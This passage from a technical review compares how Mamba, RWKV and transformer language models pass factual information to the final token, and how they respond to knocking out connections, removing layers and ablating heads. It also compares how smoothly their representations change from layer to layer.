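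Mamba has no attention scores to mask, but unrolling its recurrence gives a weight for every earlier token in each output. Endy and colleagues cut the connection from an earlier token to a later one by setting that weight to zero in every channel of a block. In Mamba-2, whose recurrence is equivalent to a form of linear attention, the weight is an entry in an attention matrix. The standard code never computes this matrix, so they rewrote the layer to compute it. Zeroing a weight leaves the recurrent state intact, so other positions can still read the earlier token from it.

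Knockout has a slightly different effect in the two architectures. In a transformer, blocking one token also increases the final token's weights on the others, because softmax weights must sum to one. If the weights on three tokens are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first raises the others to 0.6 and 0.4. A recurrence doesn't have this constraint, so if its weights are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, blocking the first leaves the others unchanged.

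Mamba's convolution causes a more serious problem. It runs before the recurrence, so the three tokens after "Music" already contain some information about "Music" when they enter the recurrence. In this short prompt, "by" is one of those three. When Sharma and colleagues removed a single token's contribution from the output of the recurrence, Mamba-2.8B could often still refer to that token. They could not subtract the leaked information exactly, because a nonlinear function follows the convolution. Endy and colleagues removed single connections anyway, and argue that the method works because it reproduces patterns known from transformers. Because of the leak, a drop in probability is good evidence that a connection matters, but the absence of a drop is weak evidence that it doesn't.

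### Blocking everything a token sends onward

Sharma and colleagues used a coarser method that also blocks information that a token passes on through the convolution. They replaced the chosen token's input to the convolution with an average vector from 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, so later tokens received nothing specific to that token from the block. They did this in ten neighbouring blocks of Mamba-2.8B at a time, on 700 facts from six relations.

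Blocking the subject lowered the probability of the correct answer in two ranges of blocks. One was at the bottom of the stack, where the model has to combine the pieces of a name. The other was blocks 43 to 48, which matches the patching result that the answer starts to depend on the final token after block 46. Blocking the non-subject words in the early and middle blocks cut the probability by up to 50%.

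Blocking only the last token of the name had its clearest effect around blocks 20 and 21. Sharma and colleagues infer that this token must represent the whole name by then for the model to recall facts about it. Above block 30, the effect followed the same pattern as when the whole name was blocked but was weaker, perhaps because the last token is not always the most informative. In "Eiffel Tower", for example, "Eiffel" identifies the subject better than "Tower" does.

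Sharma and colleagues concluded that factual information moves through Mamba much as it does through GPT models. They warned that their method cannot isolate the role of the final token, because it also cuts off the words between the subject and that token.

### The same 672 facts in Mamba and transformers

Endy and colleagues' main comparison covered the original Mamba (which they call Mamba-1), Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba (a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mamba-1) and GPT-2. They used 672 facts that all of these models answered correctly, so differences in knowledge could not affect the results. They blocked the flow of information, nine layers at a time, to the final token from one of four sources: the subject, the relation words, the first token of the prompt, or the final token itself.

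| Source blocked from the final token | GPT-2 | Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Drop in late-intermediate layers | Drop in late-intermediate layers | Drop in late-intermediate layers |
| Relation words | Large drop in early layers, fading with depth | Drop in late layers, then a sharp rise | Drop in late layers, then a rise |
| First token | Strong drop | Little effect | Little effect |
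| Final token itself | Little effect | Drop in late layers, then a sharp rise | Little effect |

The subject result is the most robust. It held for three sizes each of Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2, and in a further test for three Llama 3 and two Mistral models, which are newer transformers. It also held when Endy and colleagues tested each model on all the facts it answered correctly, instead of only the shared ones. In the Mamba models, the sensitive layers were at about 70% of the depth, or around block 45 in Mamba-2.8B. This agrees to within a few blocks with Sharma and colleagues, who found blocks 43 to 48. A closer match would mean little because Endy and colleagues label each window by its first layer and Sharma and colleagues by its middle.

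### Does Mamba really use the relation words later?

The results for relation words are harder to interpret. GPT-2's final token depends on these words in early layers, as Geva and colleagues also found, while in the Mamba models this dependence appears only in later layers. Yet when Sharma and colleagues blocked the non-subject words in Mamba-2.8B, the damage came in the early and middle blocks.

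These results can both be right, because the two experiments block different routes. Relation words might combine with one another in the lower blocks, and the final token might read the result from the recurrence much later. The convolution could also explain the discrepancy. In "Beats Music is owned by", the final token is next to "owned" and can read it through the convolution in every block. Sharma and colleagues' method cuts this route. Endy and colleagues leave it open, and they list convolution among the operations that work on each token independently, although it mixes neighbouring tokens.

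So Mamba's final token may receive information about the relation early, as GPT-2's does, through a route the knockout doesn't block. To test this, one could block both the convolution and the recurrence at once between the relation words and the final token, or use prompts with more than three tokens between the key relation word and the end.

It is also unclear whether early use of the relation words is typical of transformers. Endy and colleagues do not include it among the three traits they list as shared by their GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models: the late-intermediate flow from the subject, little use of the final token's connection to itself, and, in nearly all of them, a strong dependence on the first token.

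### Why the first token matters more in transformers

GPT-2 depends on the first token whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to read must still put its weight somewhere, often on the first token. If that token has 0.8 of the weight, blocking it multiplies all the other weights by five. A recurrence has no such constraint, so blocking the first token removes only that token's contribution.

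This difference may resolve an apparent conflict between two findings about Falcon-Mamba. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) found that the model's implied attention weights concentrate increasingly on the first token with depth, until it outweighs nearly all the others in the final layers. Yet Endy and colleagues saw little damage when they blocked that token. A token with a large weight can have little effect on the answer if removing it doesn't change the other weights.

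The attention sink also inflates GPT-2's apparent dependence on the subject, because many prompts begin with the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first position unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%, though it still came in the same layers.

### An unexplained rise to nearly 1

The strangest result came from blocking the final token's connection to itself. When Endy and colleagues did this in the last nine blocks of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. It also rose markedly in Falcon-Mamba but not in Mamba-2. By blocking the connection in fewer blocks at a time, they traced the rise in Mamba-1 to the last block. They leave the explanation to future work.

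Transformers show nothing similar. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) found that on questions with several correct answers, the final token's attention to itself raised the scores of those answers in the last layers.

The blocked connection may normally make Mamba-1 less confident in its predictions, right or wrong. Suppose the correct answer leads its only rival by 1 point in score, which gives it a probability of 0.73. If blocking the connection multiplies all score differences by five, the probability becomes 0.993. The sample contained only facts that the model already answered correctly, so a general increase in confidence would look like better recall. Repeating the experiment on facts that Mamba-1 gets wrong would distinguish this from a real improvement in recall. If the probabilities of the wrong answers also rise to nearly 1, the last block affects confidence and not knowledge.

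Either way, the last block of Mamba-1 seems to lower the probability of answers that earlier blocks favoured. This is a clear exception to the idea that every layer brings the prediction a little closer to the right answer. It is consistent with the falling perplexity in the lens results, because less confident predictions are often better on ordinary text.

### Slow channels carry the subject

The Mamba recurrence also allows a finer experiment, because its channels forget at different rates. With Ā = exp(A) as a channel's decay factor at a step size Δ of 1, the share of an old contribution that survives is

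share = Ā^(sum of Δ over the tokens since)

If the step sizes add up to 5, a channel with Ā = 0.9 keeps 59% of the contribution, while one with Ā = 0.1 keeps 0.001%. Endy and colleagues compared the slowest-decaying third of the features, which they call context-dependent, with the fastest-decaying third. Blocking the subject's connection to the final token in only the slow features did about as much damage as blocking it in all of them, while blocking it in only the fast features did almost none.

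This is partly expected from the formula, since a channel that forgets within a few tokens cannot carry a name across a sentence. But even a channel with Ā = 0.1 keeps most of its content when the step sizes are near zero (about 89% if they sum to 0.05). Mamba could therefore have used fast channels for names by keeping Δ small after each name, but apparently it doesn't. Endy and colleagues treat the finding as correlational.

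### How many layers to block at once

A nine-layer window covers 14% of the layers in Mamba-2.8B but 37.5% of those in the smallest Mamba, which has 24 blocks and 130 million parameters. That window impaired the smallest models much more than the larger ones. When Endy and colleagues repeated the experiment with windows of 1 to 15 layers, the small models behaved more like the large ones at smaller window sizes. Much of the difference therefore came from the window's size relative to the model, rather than from how the models work.

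Varying the window size also shows how widely a transfer is spread over the layers. Single-layer windows generally had weaker effects, though they revealed a few layers that mattered much more than their neighbours. In GPT-2, blocking the relation words in just one layer made no significant difference, and dependence on the first token was barely visible until the windows grew. Several neighbouring layers must therefore be able to carry the same information, so the transfer through these connections is gradual in the sense that no single layer is essential to it. In Mamba-1, by contrast, one block produces the rise.

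### Facts given in the prompt

A model stores a fact like the ownership of Beats Music in its weights, and the token mixer only has to carry it to the final token. If the prompt supplies the fact, the model must also link the parts of the fact as it processes the prompt. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) studied where different architectures make that link. They trained small models on sequences such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the correct continuation is 3 because 3 followed the earlier C.

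Their main models had two layers, and each sequence contained 32 pairs. They corrupted the relevant key (the earlier C) and then restored the original stream at one position between the two layers. The position that repairs the answer shows what the first layer has done:

- If restoring at the value (3) works, the first layer has already attached the key to the value, and the second layer looks it up. This two-step process is called induction.
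- If restoring at the query (the final C) works, the first layer has already retrieved the answer.
- If restoring at the key works, the information about the key has not yet moved.

These are the probabilities of the correct answer, in percent, for the widest models. The Based architecture alternates short convolutions with linear attention, and DeltaNet is another recurrent architecture.

| Model | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
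|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

Attention and Based models perform the task across two layers, while Mamba and DeltaNet use one. Results from one-layer models confirm this. Mamba reached 96% accuracy with one layer, slightly more than with two, while a one-layer attention model failed.

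Mamba can do both steps in one block because the block contains two token mixers, a convolution and a recurrence. Arora and colleagues found that the convolution usually carried the key past its value to the next key. In the example, the link between C and 3 forms at F, and the recurrence then retrieves it at the query. Without the convolution, Mamba could not learn the task at all.

They then used a harder task, in which a grammar generates the sequences and a key can be several tokens away from its value. Mamba learned this task even without its convolution. It did so in two steps, attaching the key to the value in the first layer, as attention does. How many layers recall takes therefore depends on the block's components and the task, not only on whether the model is recurrent.

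Larger models trained on real text show some of the same behaviour. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that in Mamba-370M, the convolution in layer 39 of 48 shifts names one position forward, and the layer then writes to the final token. They also looked for the smallest sets of layers that had to move information between tokens for the model to pick the right name, and every set included layers 15 and 39.

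However, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found a two-step process in large recurrent models as well as in Llama-3.1-8B. Some heads gather each segment of the prompt, such as an answer option, into its last token, and other heads combine these summaries to find the answer. They attribute the apparent conflict with Arora and colleagues' results to that study's shallow models and synthetic tasks. One of their recurrent models, Llamba, was trained to imitate Llama and may have copied its method, so the results from Falcon-Mamba are better evidence.

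In all three models, removing layers from the top down steadily lowered scores on knowledge tests. Scores on a multiple-choice exam, which requires the model to find the letter of the right option in the prompt, held up until one particular layer was removed and then collapsed. So stored knowledge builds up gradually in these models, but looking something up in the prompt can depend on one or two layers, whether or not the model uses attention.

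### Which parts of the timing follow the token mixer

Subject information reaches the final token late, at similar relative depths, in models with softmax attention and in models with two kinds of recurrence. Its late arrival therefore does not depend on attention. This counts against the mixer explanation, which predicts that the depth should vary with the mixer. The task explanation fits better because it predicts that recall at the name comes before the information moves to the final token. But none of the explanations predicts that this move should happen about 70% of the way through the layers.

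The token mixer has more influence on how a model links facts within the prompt. The best evidence is an experiment by Arora and colleagues that removed Mamba's convolution, because it changed only that component. The link then formed at a different token, and recall took two layers instead of one. How much a model depends on the first token also seems to depend on the mixer, and the softmax is a plausible cause.

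Mamba's late use of relation words may also be a mixer effect, but this is uncertain because information can still pass through the convolution. Recurrence alone cannot explain the rise to nearly 1, because Mamba-2 is also recurrent and does not show it.

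## What happens when layers are removed

Knockout cuts one connection between two tokens and leaves the rest of the layer running. Layer ablation is a cruder test that bypasses a whole layer, without retraining the model, and measures how much the loss rises. The later layers therefore receive a residual stream that lacks one update.

### Why a small loss is ambiguous

Residual image classifiers perform almost as well with a single layer removed. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls this strong support for the idea that neighbouring layers encode similar representations. On this reading, removing a layer does little harm because that layer made only a modest change to the residual stream.

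However, a layer can also be cheap to remove because another layer can do its job, or because it does almost nothing. Here are the costs of removing two layers, A and B, in three imaginary networks:

| The two layers | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add separate parts of the answer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Can each supply the same part | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Contribute nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

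Only the first network integrates information gradually. Removing several layers together helps to reveal layers that back each other up, because performance then drops by more than the sum of the drops from removing each layer alone. But this can also happen because each removal makes the stream less like what the remaining layers normally receive.

The design of pre-norm models tends to make their deep layers do little. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *ShortGPT* that in a newly initialised model the stream's length grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the updates stay about the same size. If every update has length 1 and is perpendicular to the stream, the stream has length 2 after four updates and 8 after 64 (ignoring the embedding), so the fifth update turns it by 27 degrees and the 65th by only 7. Because the next layer normalises its input, only the change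 in direction affects it. *Void in Language Models* (2025) describes a related account, the "Curse of Depth", in which the stream's variance can grow exponentially and deep layers come close to passing their input through unchanged. Mamba and RWKV are also pre-norm, so the same could happen in them.

### The transformer baseline

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, skipped each layer in turn in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and also swapped neighbouring layers. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. The main exception was the first layer. Without it, the models spread their predictions over a very large number of words. Lad and colleagues see this layer as more an extension of the embedding than a normal layer.

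Swapping two layers in the middle of the stack did less harm than deleting one. This suggests that these layers contribute something, because deleting a layer that did nothing would do no harm. Their contributions seem to survive a small change of order, as one would expect if each layer adds a fairly independent piece to a sum.

Lad and colleagues also propose that layers do different work at different depths. The lowest layers combine word fragments into words and names, and the next group builds up features of the text. The second half of the model turns those features into predictions, and the last layer sharpens the result. Lad and colleagues attribute the robustness partly to residual connections, which may let training form many shallow sub-networks that jointly determine the output. On this account, models tolerate the loss of layers because the sub-networks are redundant as well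 as because layers refine the prediction.

Men and colleagues removed many layers at once, choosing those that changed the direction of the residual stream least. Llama-2-13B kept 92% of its average benchmark score after losing about a quarter of its parameters. Scores on some tasks fell much more than the average. Llama-2-7B kept 86% overall, but its summarization score fell from 19.4 to 0.7, perhaps because errors accumulate when a model generates text.

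The removable layers were mostly in the middle and later parts of the stack. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) and several other studies with this result. It also cites 2026 work by Kim and colleagues, who found that the objective used to select layers substantially changes which ones look redundant in Llama and Qwen models. Redundancy may therefore depend on both the model and the test.

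The last layer is not redundant, since removing it from Llama-2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Nearly all of the increase came from removing its MLP, because removing only the attention raised perplexity to 7.65. Men and colleagues suggest that the final MLP works as part of the output step.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured how skipping a layer changes the computations in all later layers. Nearly all layers mattered for the current output token, but those in the second half depended very little on one another, which is closer to many separate additions than to a chain of steps. The paper also fitted linear maps between the layers of a shallow model and an independently trained deeper one. Layers matched best at the same relative depth, so the deeper model seems to spread the same computation over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of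 Large Language Models?* (2025) found that Qwen-2.5 models underuse their depth at every size and across training types and task difficulties, though its measures were somewhat unstable.

### Removing blocks from Mamba and RWKV

Men and colleagues ran the same procedure on Mamba-2.8B and on a 7-billion-parameter RWKV-5. Their headline figures, in the third column below, overstate how well all the models withstand the removal of layers, because many of the tests are multiple-choice and a model that guesses still scores well above zero. The last two columns correct for this on HellaSwag (four options) and PIQA (two options) by giving the share of the model's advantage over guessing that remained.

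| Model | Share removed | Average score kept | HellaSwag advantage kept | PIQA advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8B | 25.0% | 90% | 74% | 74% |
| RWKV-5 7B | 25.0% | 73% | 36% | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B | 27.1% | 86% | 61% | 59% |
| Llama-2-13B | 24.6% | 92% | 84% | 79% |

Mamba falls between the two Llama models, and RWKV does worse than both. The four models differ in size and training, so their exact order means little. But the results show no sign of a divide between models with and without attention, and a model clearly does not need attention to tolerate layer removal.

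In *Mamba-Shedder*, Muñoz, Yuan and Jain (2025) instead removed the block whose absence raised perplexity least on a calibration text, then scored the remaining blocks again before each further removal. In a separate experiment, they removed only the recurrence from chosen blocks. Perplexity here is measured on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and accuracy is the average over seven tests.

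| Removed | Mamba-2.8B: perplexity | Mamba-2.8B: accuracy | Mamba-2 2.7B: perplexity | Mamba-2 2.7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.23 | 59.9% | 4.10 | 60.2% |
| 7 of 64 blocks | 4.94 | 57.7% | 8.43 | 56.2% |
| 14 of 64 blocks | 7.51 | 53.8% | 11.53 | 52.8% |
| 16 of 64 recurrences | 9.23 | 49.8% | 4.26 | 59.8% |
| 24 of 64 recurrences | 22.55 | 44.1% | 14.95 | 55.5% |

The original Mamba loses less performance than Mamba-2 when whole blocks are removed, but far more when recurrences are removed. Both models have 64 blocks and were trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, so neither depth nor the amount of training data explains the difference. Muñoz and colleagues suggest Mamba-2's design changes or differences in training as possible causes.

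Removing a quarter of Mamba-2's recurrences lowers its accuracy by only 0.4 points. The affected blocks can then mix tokens only through the short convolution, so most of what they contribute must come from information already at or near the current position. In the original Mamba, removing 16 recurrences did more damage than removing 14 whole blocks. One possible reason is that a block without its recurrence still writes to the residual stream, and a wrong update may be worse than none. Because the two related models respond so differently to the same operation, neither result alone supports conclusions about recurrence in general.

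In Falcon-Mamba-7B, perplexity rose gradually from 3.15 to 5.63 as 15 blocks were removed, then jumped to 39.3 when five more were removed. If blocks served as backups for one another, perplexity would jump like this once the last backup was removed. It would also jump if the procedure removed the least important blocks first and only more important ones were left. The jump also exaggerates the general damage. Average accuracy fell from 64.1% to 55.7%, and LAMBADA alone accounted for more than half of that drop.

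### Small blocks look more expendable

Because a Mamba-2.8B block is only half the size of a Pythia-2.8B layer, removing one should do less damage. Lad and colleagues suspect the same effect within transformers. GPT-2 tolerated deletions better than Pythia did, and one reason they give is that its layers have fewer parameters. (The other is dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy.)

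Comparing models after removing the same share of parameters from each, such as 25%, eliminates most of this bias but not all of it. Suppose a transformer has two layers, each with an attention component that can be removed harmlessly and an MLP whose removal does 4 units of damage. Removing half the components by cutting a whole layer does 4 units of damage. If the four components were separate blocks, the two attention components could be removed instead, with no damage. In the last layer of Llama-2-7B, the damage is split about this unevenly. Pruning by whole layers therefore favours models with small blocks, which may partly explain why Mamba, with 64 blocks, did better than RWKV, with 32 larger layers. It cannot explain why RWKV did worse than Llama-2-7B, which also has 32 layers.

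A fairer test would remove each pair of neighbouring Mamba blocks and compare the damage with that from removing the single Pythia layer at the same relative depth.

### Where in the stack the damage falls

Abbes and colleagues bypassed layers one at a time in 17 models and recorded the rise in loss on ten tasks, from writing code to answering questions about a text. They call this rise a layer's Necessity. It was concentrated near the input in transformers and at both ends of the stack in Mamba.

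This table shows the first layer's share of the total damage and the layers that typically ranked among the most costly to remove, counting from 0:

| Model | Number of layers | First layer's share of damage | Typical most costly layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 54% | 0, 1, 2, 7, 14, 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 61% | 0, 7, 11–13, 24 |
| Mamba-370M | 48 | 29% | 0, 39, 45, 46, 47 |
| Mamba-790M | 48 | 9% | 0, 1, 34, 46, 47 |
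| Mamba-2.8B | 64 | 7% | 0, 35, 44, 60, 61 |

The contrast between transformers and Mamba is real but less tidy than "one end against both ends". Apart from the first layer, the transformer layers that are damaging to remove are scattered, as Abbes and colleagues say. They include the last layer in Llama-3.1-8B, and the last layer also mattered in Llama-2-7B. In Mamba, the blocks that are damaging to remove include some well below the top, such as 35 and 44 in Mamba-2.8B. Block 44 lies in the range where Sharma and colleagues found information about the subject reaching the final token, although the tasks were different.

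The most striking difference is in the first layer, which accounts for an average of 62% of the damage in transformers and 19% in the four Mamba models. Block size cannot explain a gap this large. The first layer's share is 49% in Llama-3.2-3B and 7% in the similarly sized Mamba-2.8B. Even if Mamba's second block mattered as much as its first, the two together would account for at most about 14%. These figures are shares of the total damage, so very high damage from removing the first layer makes every other layer's share small without reducing the damage from removing those layers.

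This result supports the mixer explanation, which predicts that damage will fall on different parts of the stack. The support would be stronger if the comparison had included Pythia. The Llama and Qwen models were trained on far more text than Mamba, and on different text, so training could also have shaped the profiles.

### Damage and fine-tuning

The main result of Abbes and colleagues concerns how a layer's Necessity relates to its Plasticity, the amount the layer changes when the model trains on a new task. To measure Plasticity, they froze the original weights, added small trainable matrices to the layers (a method called LoRA), and calculated the size of the learned change in each layer. They then ranked the layers by each measure and computed the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed.

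| Models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Eight transformers, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | −0.74 to −0.06 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.01 |
| Four Mamba models, 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters | +0.22 to +0.28 |
| RWKV-6 3B | +0.54 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | −0.02 |

In the smaller transformers, the layers whose removal does the most damage are near the bottom and the layers that fine-tuning changes most are near the top, so the damage from removing a layer is negatively correlated with how much fine-tuning changes it. In Mamba, fine-tuning mostly changes the middle layers, which overlap somewhat with the layers whose removal does the most damage.

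Removing the first layer does so much damage that it might have produced the negative correlations by itself, so Abbes and colleagues repeated the calculation without that layer. The average for transformers up to 14 billion parameters moved only from −0.39 to −0.35, and Mamba's stayed at +0.24. Under their theory, every transformer's correlation should have weakened, but Qwen3-14B's strengthened from −0.06 to −0.10. They also retrained 13 of the models by updating all the weights instead of using LoRA, and the correlation kept the same sign in every model.

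Only Necessity bears on gradual integration, because it measures how much the trained model relies on what a layer already does. Plasticity measures where new training changes the model. Two models could build up their predictions in the same way but change in different layers during fine-tuning, which would alter the correlation. The correlation is more useful for predicting forgetting. When Abbes and colleagues trained only the most plastic layers of transformers on one task and then another, perplexity on the first task rose by a factor of 3.2, compared with 2.3 when they trained only the least plastic layers. In the Mamba-type models, the factors were 2.1 and 2.0.

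The sign of the correlation can also vary between models with the same architecture. Falcon-Mamba-7B, which uses the original Mamba design, has a correlation of about zero, as do the two largest transformers.

### Does each Mamba layer read the current token directly?

Abbes and colleagues offer a theory of why the profiles differ. It starts from an approximation that holds for any residual network. If u(l) is the update of layer l and g is the gradient of the loss at the top of a stack of L layers, then

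damage from removing layer l ≈ −g · (I + F′(L−1)) × … × (I + F′(l+1)) u(l)

The product contains one factor for each later layer. An update from an early layer passes through more layers, so more of the later computation builds on it. The paper acknowledges that early layers do not necessarily matter most, because later layers can also shrink or cancel an update. The formula has no term specific to attention, so it also applies to Mamba and cannot by itself explain why Mamba would behave differently.

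The gate in each Mamba layer reads the residual stream, as Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also describe it. Block 30 therefore gets the token's embedding only as one term in a sum that also contains the updates of blocks 0 to 29, just as the attention and MLP in layer 30 of a transformer do. This contradicts one proposed explanation, that every Mamba layer reads the current token directly through its gate, in which case information about the input would enter at every depth and the first layer would have no special role.

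The formal version of the theory also assumes that no path in a transformer bypasses the first layer. But the residual connection does, and the ablation experiment depends on that connection.

Their other reason is that Mamba's decay factors are smaller than 1, which they say makes a layer's influence on other layers fade with distance. But those factors act from token to token inside one layer, not on the residual stream that connects the layers.

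The conclusion would not follow even if influence did fade with depth. If an update's effect halved with every block above it, the top few blocks of a 64-block model would cause nearly all the damage, but the theorem implies that the lower half's share is within about three percentage points of 50%.

So the difference in profiles has no good explanation. Abbes and colleagues propose a useful experiment, which is to build a transformer that receives the token's embedding again at every layer. If Necessity and Plasticity still go in opposite directions there, they write, the cause must be something else, perhaps the way each layer is divided into attention and an MLP. That explanation seems more promising, because a transformer's first layer has an MLP that can rework every token's vector at once, whereas Mamba has no separate MLP and may spread the same job over several blocks. Mamba-3 has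 separate MLPs, so it would be a good model to test.

### A layer the model cannot do without

Averages over layers can hide a layer that is essential for a particular task. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso gave Mamba-370M prompts in which three friends go somewhere and two of them then give something to the third, whose name the model must supply. If the friends are Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, and Lauren and Isaac are the givers, the correct answer is "Lucas". The model is right about 96% of the time. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso set the output of each of the 48 layers to zero in turn and found that layers 0 and 39 were essential.

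Researchers could also control the answer at layer 39. They took the input to that layer's recurrence just after a name, subtracted the average vector for that name, and added the average vector for another. The model's answer switched to the new name more than 95% of the time. So the information that decides the answer passes through this one layer, in a form that can be edited by simply adding and subtracting vectors.

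Yet Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could remove about half of the same model's layers with little effect by repeatedly deleting the layer whose removal reduced accuracy least. They found the same in GPT-2 small. These results are limited evidence of gradual integration because the task was narrow. Layers that handle arithmetic or computer code would seem unnecessary on a test about names. Tolerance on ordinary text is better evidence because ordinary text draws on a wider range of the model's abilities.

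In experiments by Abbes and colleagues, layer 39 is also among the layers whose removal hurts Mamba-370M most, though their ten tasks did not include this one. The layer therefore probably does something more general than tracking names. Its importance is notable because a single block is only about 2% of the model's stack. The model may build up its representation of each name gradually in the lower layers, but the step that brings the right name to the final token depends heavily on this one layer.

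### Several sets of heads can be necessary at once

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) shows why it can be a mistake to conclude that layer 39 is the one place where Mamba-370M solves the task. The paper studies Mamba-2, which groups its channels into heads, each with a single step size Δ. Some heads use an especially large Δ at boundaries, such as a newline or the marker that opens a text, and so write those tokens strongly into the state.

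In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, about 5% of the heads respond selectively to the opening marker. Zeroing their output raised the loss on the next eight tokens by 1.70 nats more than zeroing a random set of the same size. An increase of one nat multiplies perplexity by about 2.7. A second set, made up of the heads with the highest activation, shared only 13 of its 254 heads with the first. Zeroing it raised the loss by 2.40 nats more than zeroing the random sets did.

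To check whether the 13 shared heads caused both effects, Jiang and Zhang also tested the rest of each set without them. The remaining selective heads still had an effect of 0.82 nats, while the remaining high-activation heads had almost none. For predicting newlines, the effects were 6.58 and 1.68 nats, respectively. The shared heads therefore explain only part of the damage.

Both sets are necessary, since removing either one greatly reduces performance. If they could replace each other, removing one would have little effect. An ablation can show that a component is necessary, but not that the other components are unnecessary. Likewise, the name task depends on more than layer 39, since removing layer 0 also ruins performance on it.

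It is unclear how widely this holds. In the original Mamba, where every channel has its own Δ, the selective channels matched the damage more closely. But a different set of channels with similarly strong activation was just as essential in a test of retrieving a fact from a long text. Four Pythia models showed no comparable pattern of overlapping sets. Jiang and Zhang suspect the cause is that Mamba-2 shares Δ across a head, but Mamba-2 also differs from the original in head size and state size, and their controls could not separate these effects.

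Their experiments also agree with the layer-removal results about the first block. In the smallest Mamba, zeroing the selective channels in the first block alone produced 46% of the effect of zeroing them everywhere, compared with 13% in Mamba-2.8B. The first block's share of the total damage that Abbes and colleagues measured fell similarly, from 30% to 7%. Transformers show no consistent trend. From the smallest to the largest model, the first layer's share fell from 89% to 60% in Qwen3 but rose from 32% to 61% in Llama.

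## How smoothly representations change from layer to layer

Removing a layer shows how much a model depends on that layer's update. Researchers can also leave the model intact and record the residual stream after every layer to see how it changes. This tests the fourth claim about gradual integration, that successive updates are small and consistent.

The broadest comparison is *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025). Its revised version covers 21 models: six transformers, six hybrids and nine recurrent models, which the paper calls SSMs. Representations change slightly more steadily across layers in the recurrent models than in transformers with the same number of layers. But a sudden jump between layers barely affects the measure used, so this result is weaker evidence of gradual integration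 than it may seem.

### A ratio for steadiness

Take a single number in the stream and follow it from the embedding up through L layers, which gives the values z(0), …, z(L). Its local variation is the average distance between each value and the midpoint of its two neighbours:

V_local = average over l of |z(l) − (z(l−1) + z(l+1))/2|

This is zero if the number changes by the same amount at every layer. The global variation, V_global, is the standard deviation of all L + 1 values. Hoang and colleagues average each quantity over all the tokens of a text and all the numbers in the stream, and divide:

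ρ = V_local / V_global

Here is the calculation for one number at four successive depths:

| Values | Local variation | Global variation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1.12 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0.75 | 1.30 | 0.58 |
| 0, 3, 0, 3 | 3 | 1.50 | 2 |

In the second row, the second value is at the midpoint of its neighbours and the third is 1.5 away from the midpoint of its neighbours, so the average distance is 0.75. Multiplying all the values by ten would not change the ratio, so it measures how consistent the updates are, regardless of their size.

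It also tends to fall as models get deeper. Hoang and colleagues calculate what would happen if every update were an independent random draw, so that the stream took a random walk. The ratio would then be at least

√(6(L + 1) / (πL(L + 2)))

which is 0.28 for 24 layers and 0.17 for 64. A 64-block Mamba would look steadier than a 32-layer Pythia even if both moved at random, so only models of equal depth allow a fair comparison.

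### Recurrent models and transformers at equal depth

| Layers or blocks | Recurrent models | Transformers | Random walk, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.244–0.263 (five models) | 0.289–0.324 (two models) | 0.277 |
| 64 | 0.133–0.148 (two models) | 0.205 (one model) | 0.171 |

At both 24 and 64 layers, the recurrent models are below the random-walk value, and the transformers are near it or a little above. The 64-layer comparison is weak because it compares Mamba-2.8B and Mamba-2 2.7B with Qwen2.5-32B, a transformer more than ten times their size. The 24-layer comparison is better, though its transformers, GPT-Neo-1.3B and Pythia-1.4B, are both old designs.

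Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer transformer, is an exception to the pattern. On news articles, its average local variation is 0.07 and its global variation is 0.36, a ratio of about 0.19. The random-walk value for its 32 layers is at least 0.24, so a transformer can also be steadier than a random walk. The study has no recurrent model with 32 layers to compare it with.

The result also depends on how the change is measured. Hoang and colleagues tried a version based on root mean squares, which gives more weight to the numbers in the stream that vary most. On two tasks, Mamba-2 1.3B's ratio was 58% and 53% of GPT-Neo-1.3B's by the original measure, but 82% and 89% by the new one. Mamba-2 has 48 blocks and GPT-Neo has 24 layers, and for random walks that difference alone would lower the figure to 71%. So by the second measure, Mamba-2 is no steadier than expected from its depth. When Hoang and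 colleagues subtracted the average token vector at each layer before measuring, the order reversed on one of the two inputs they tested.

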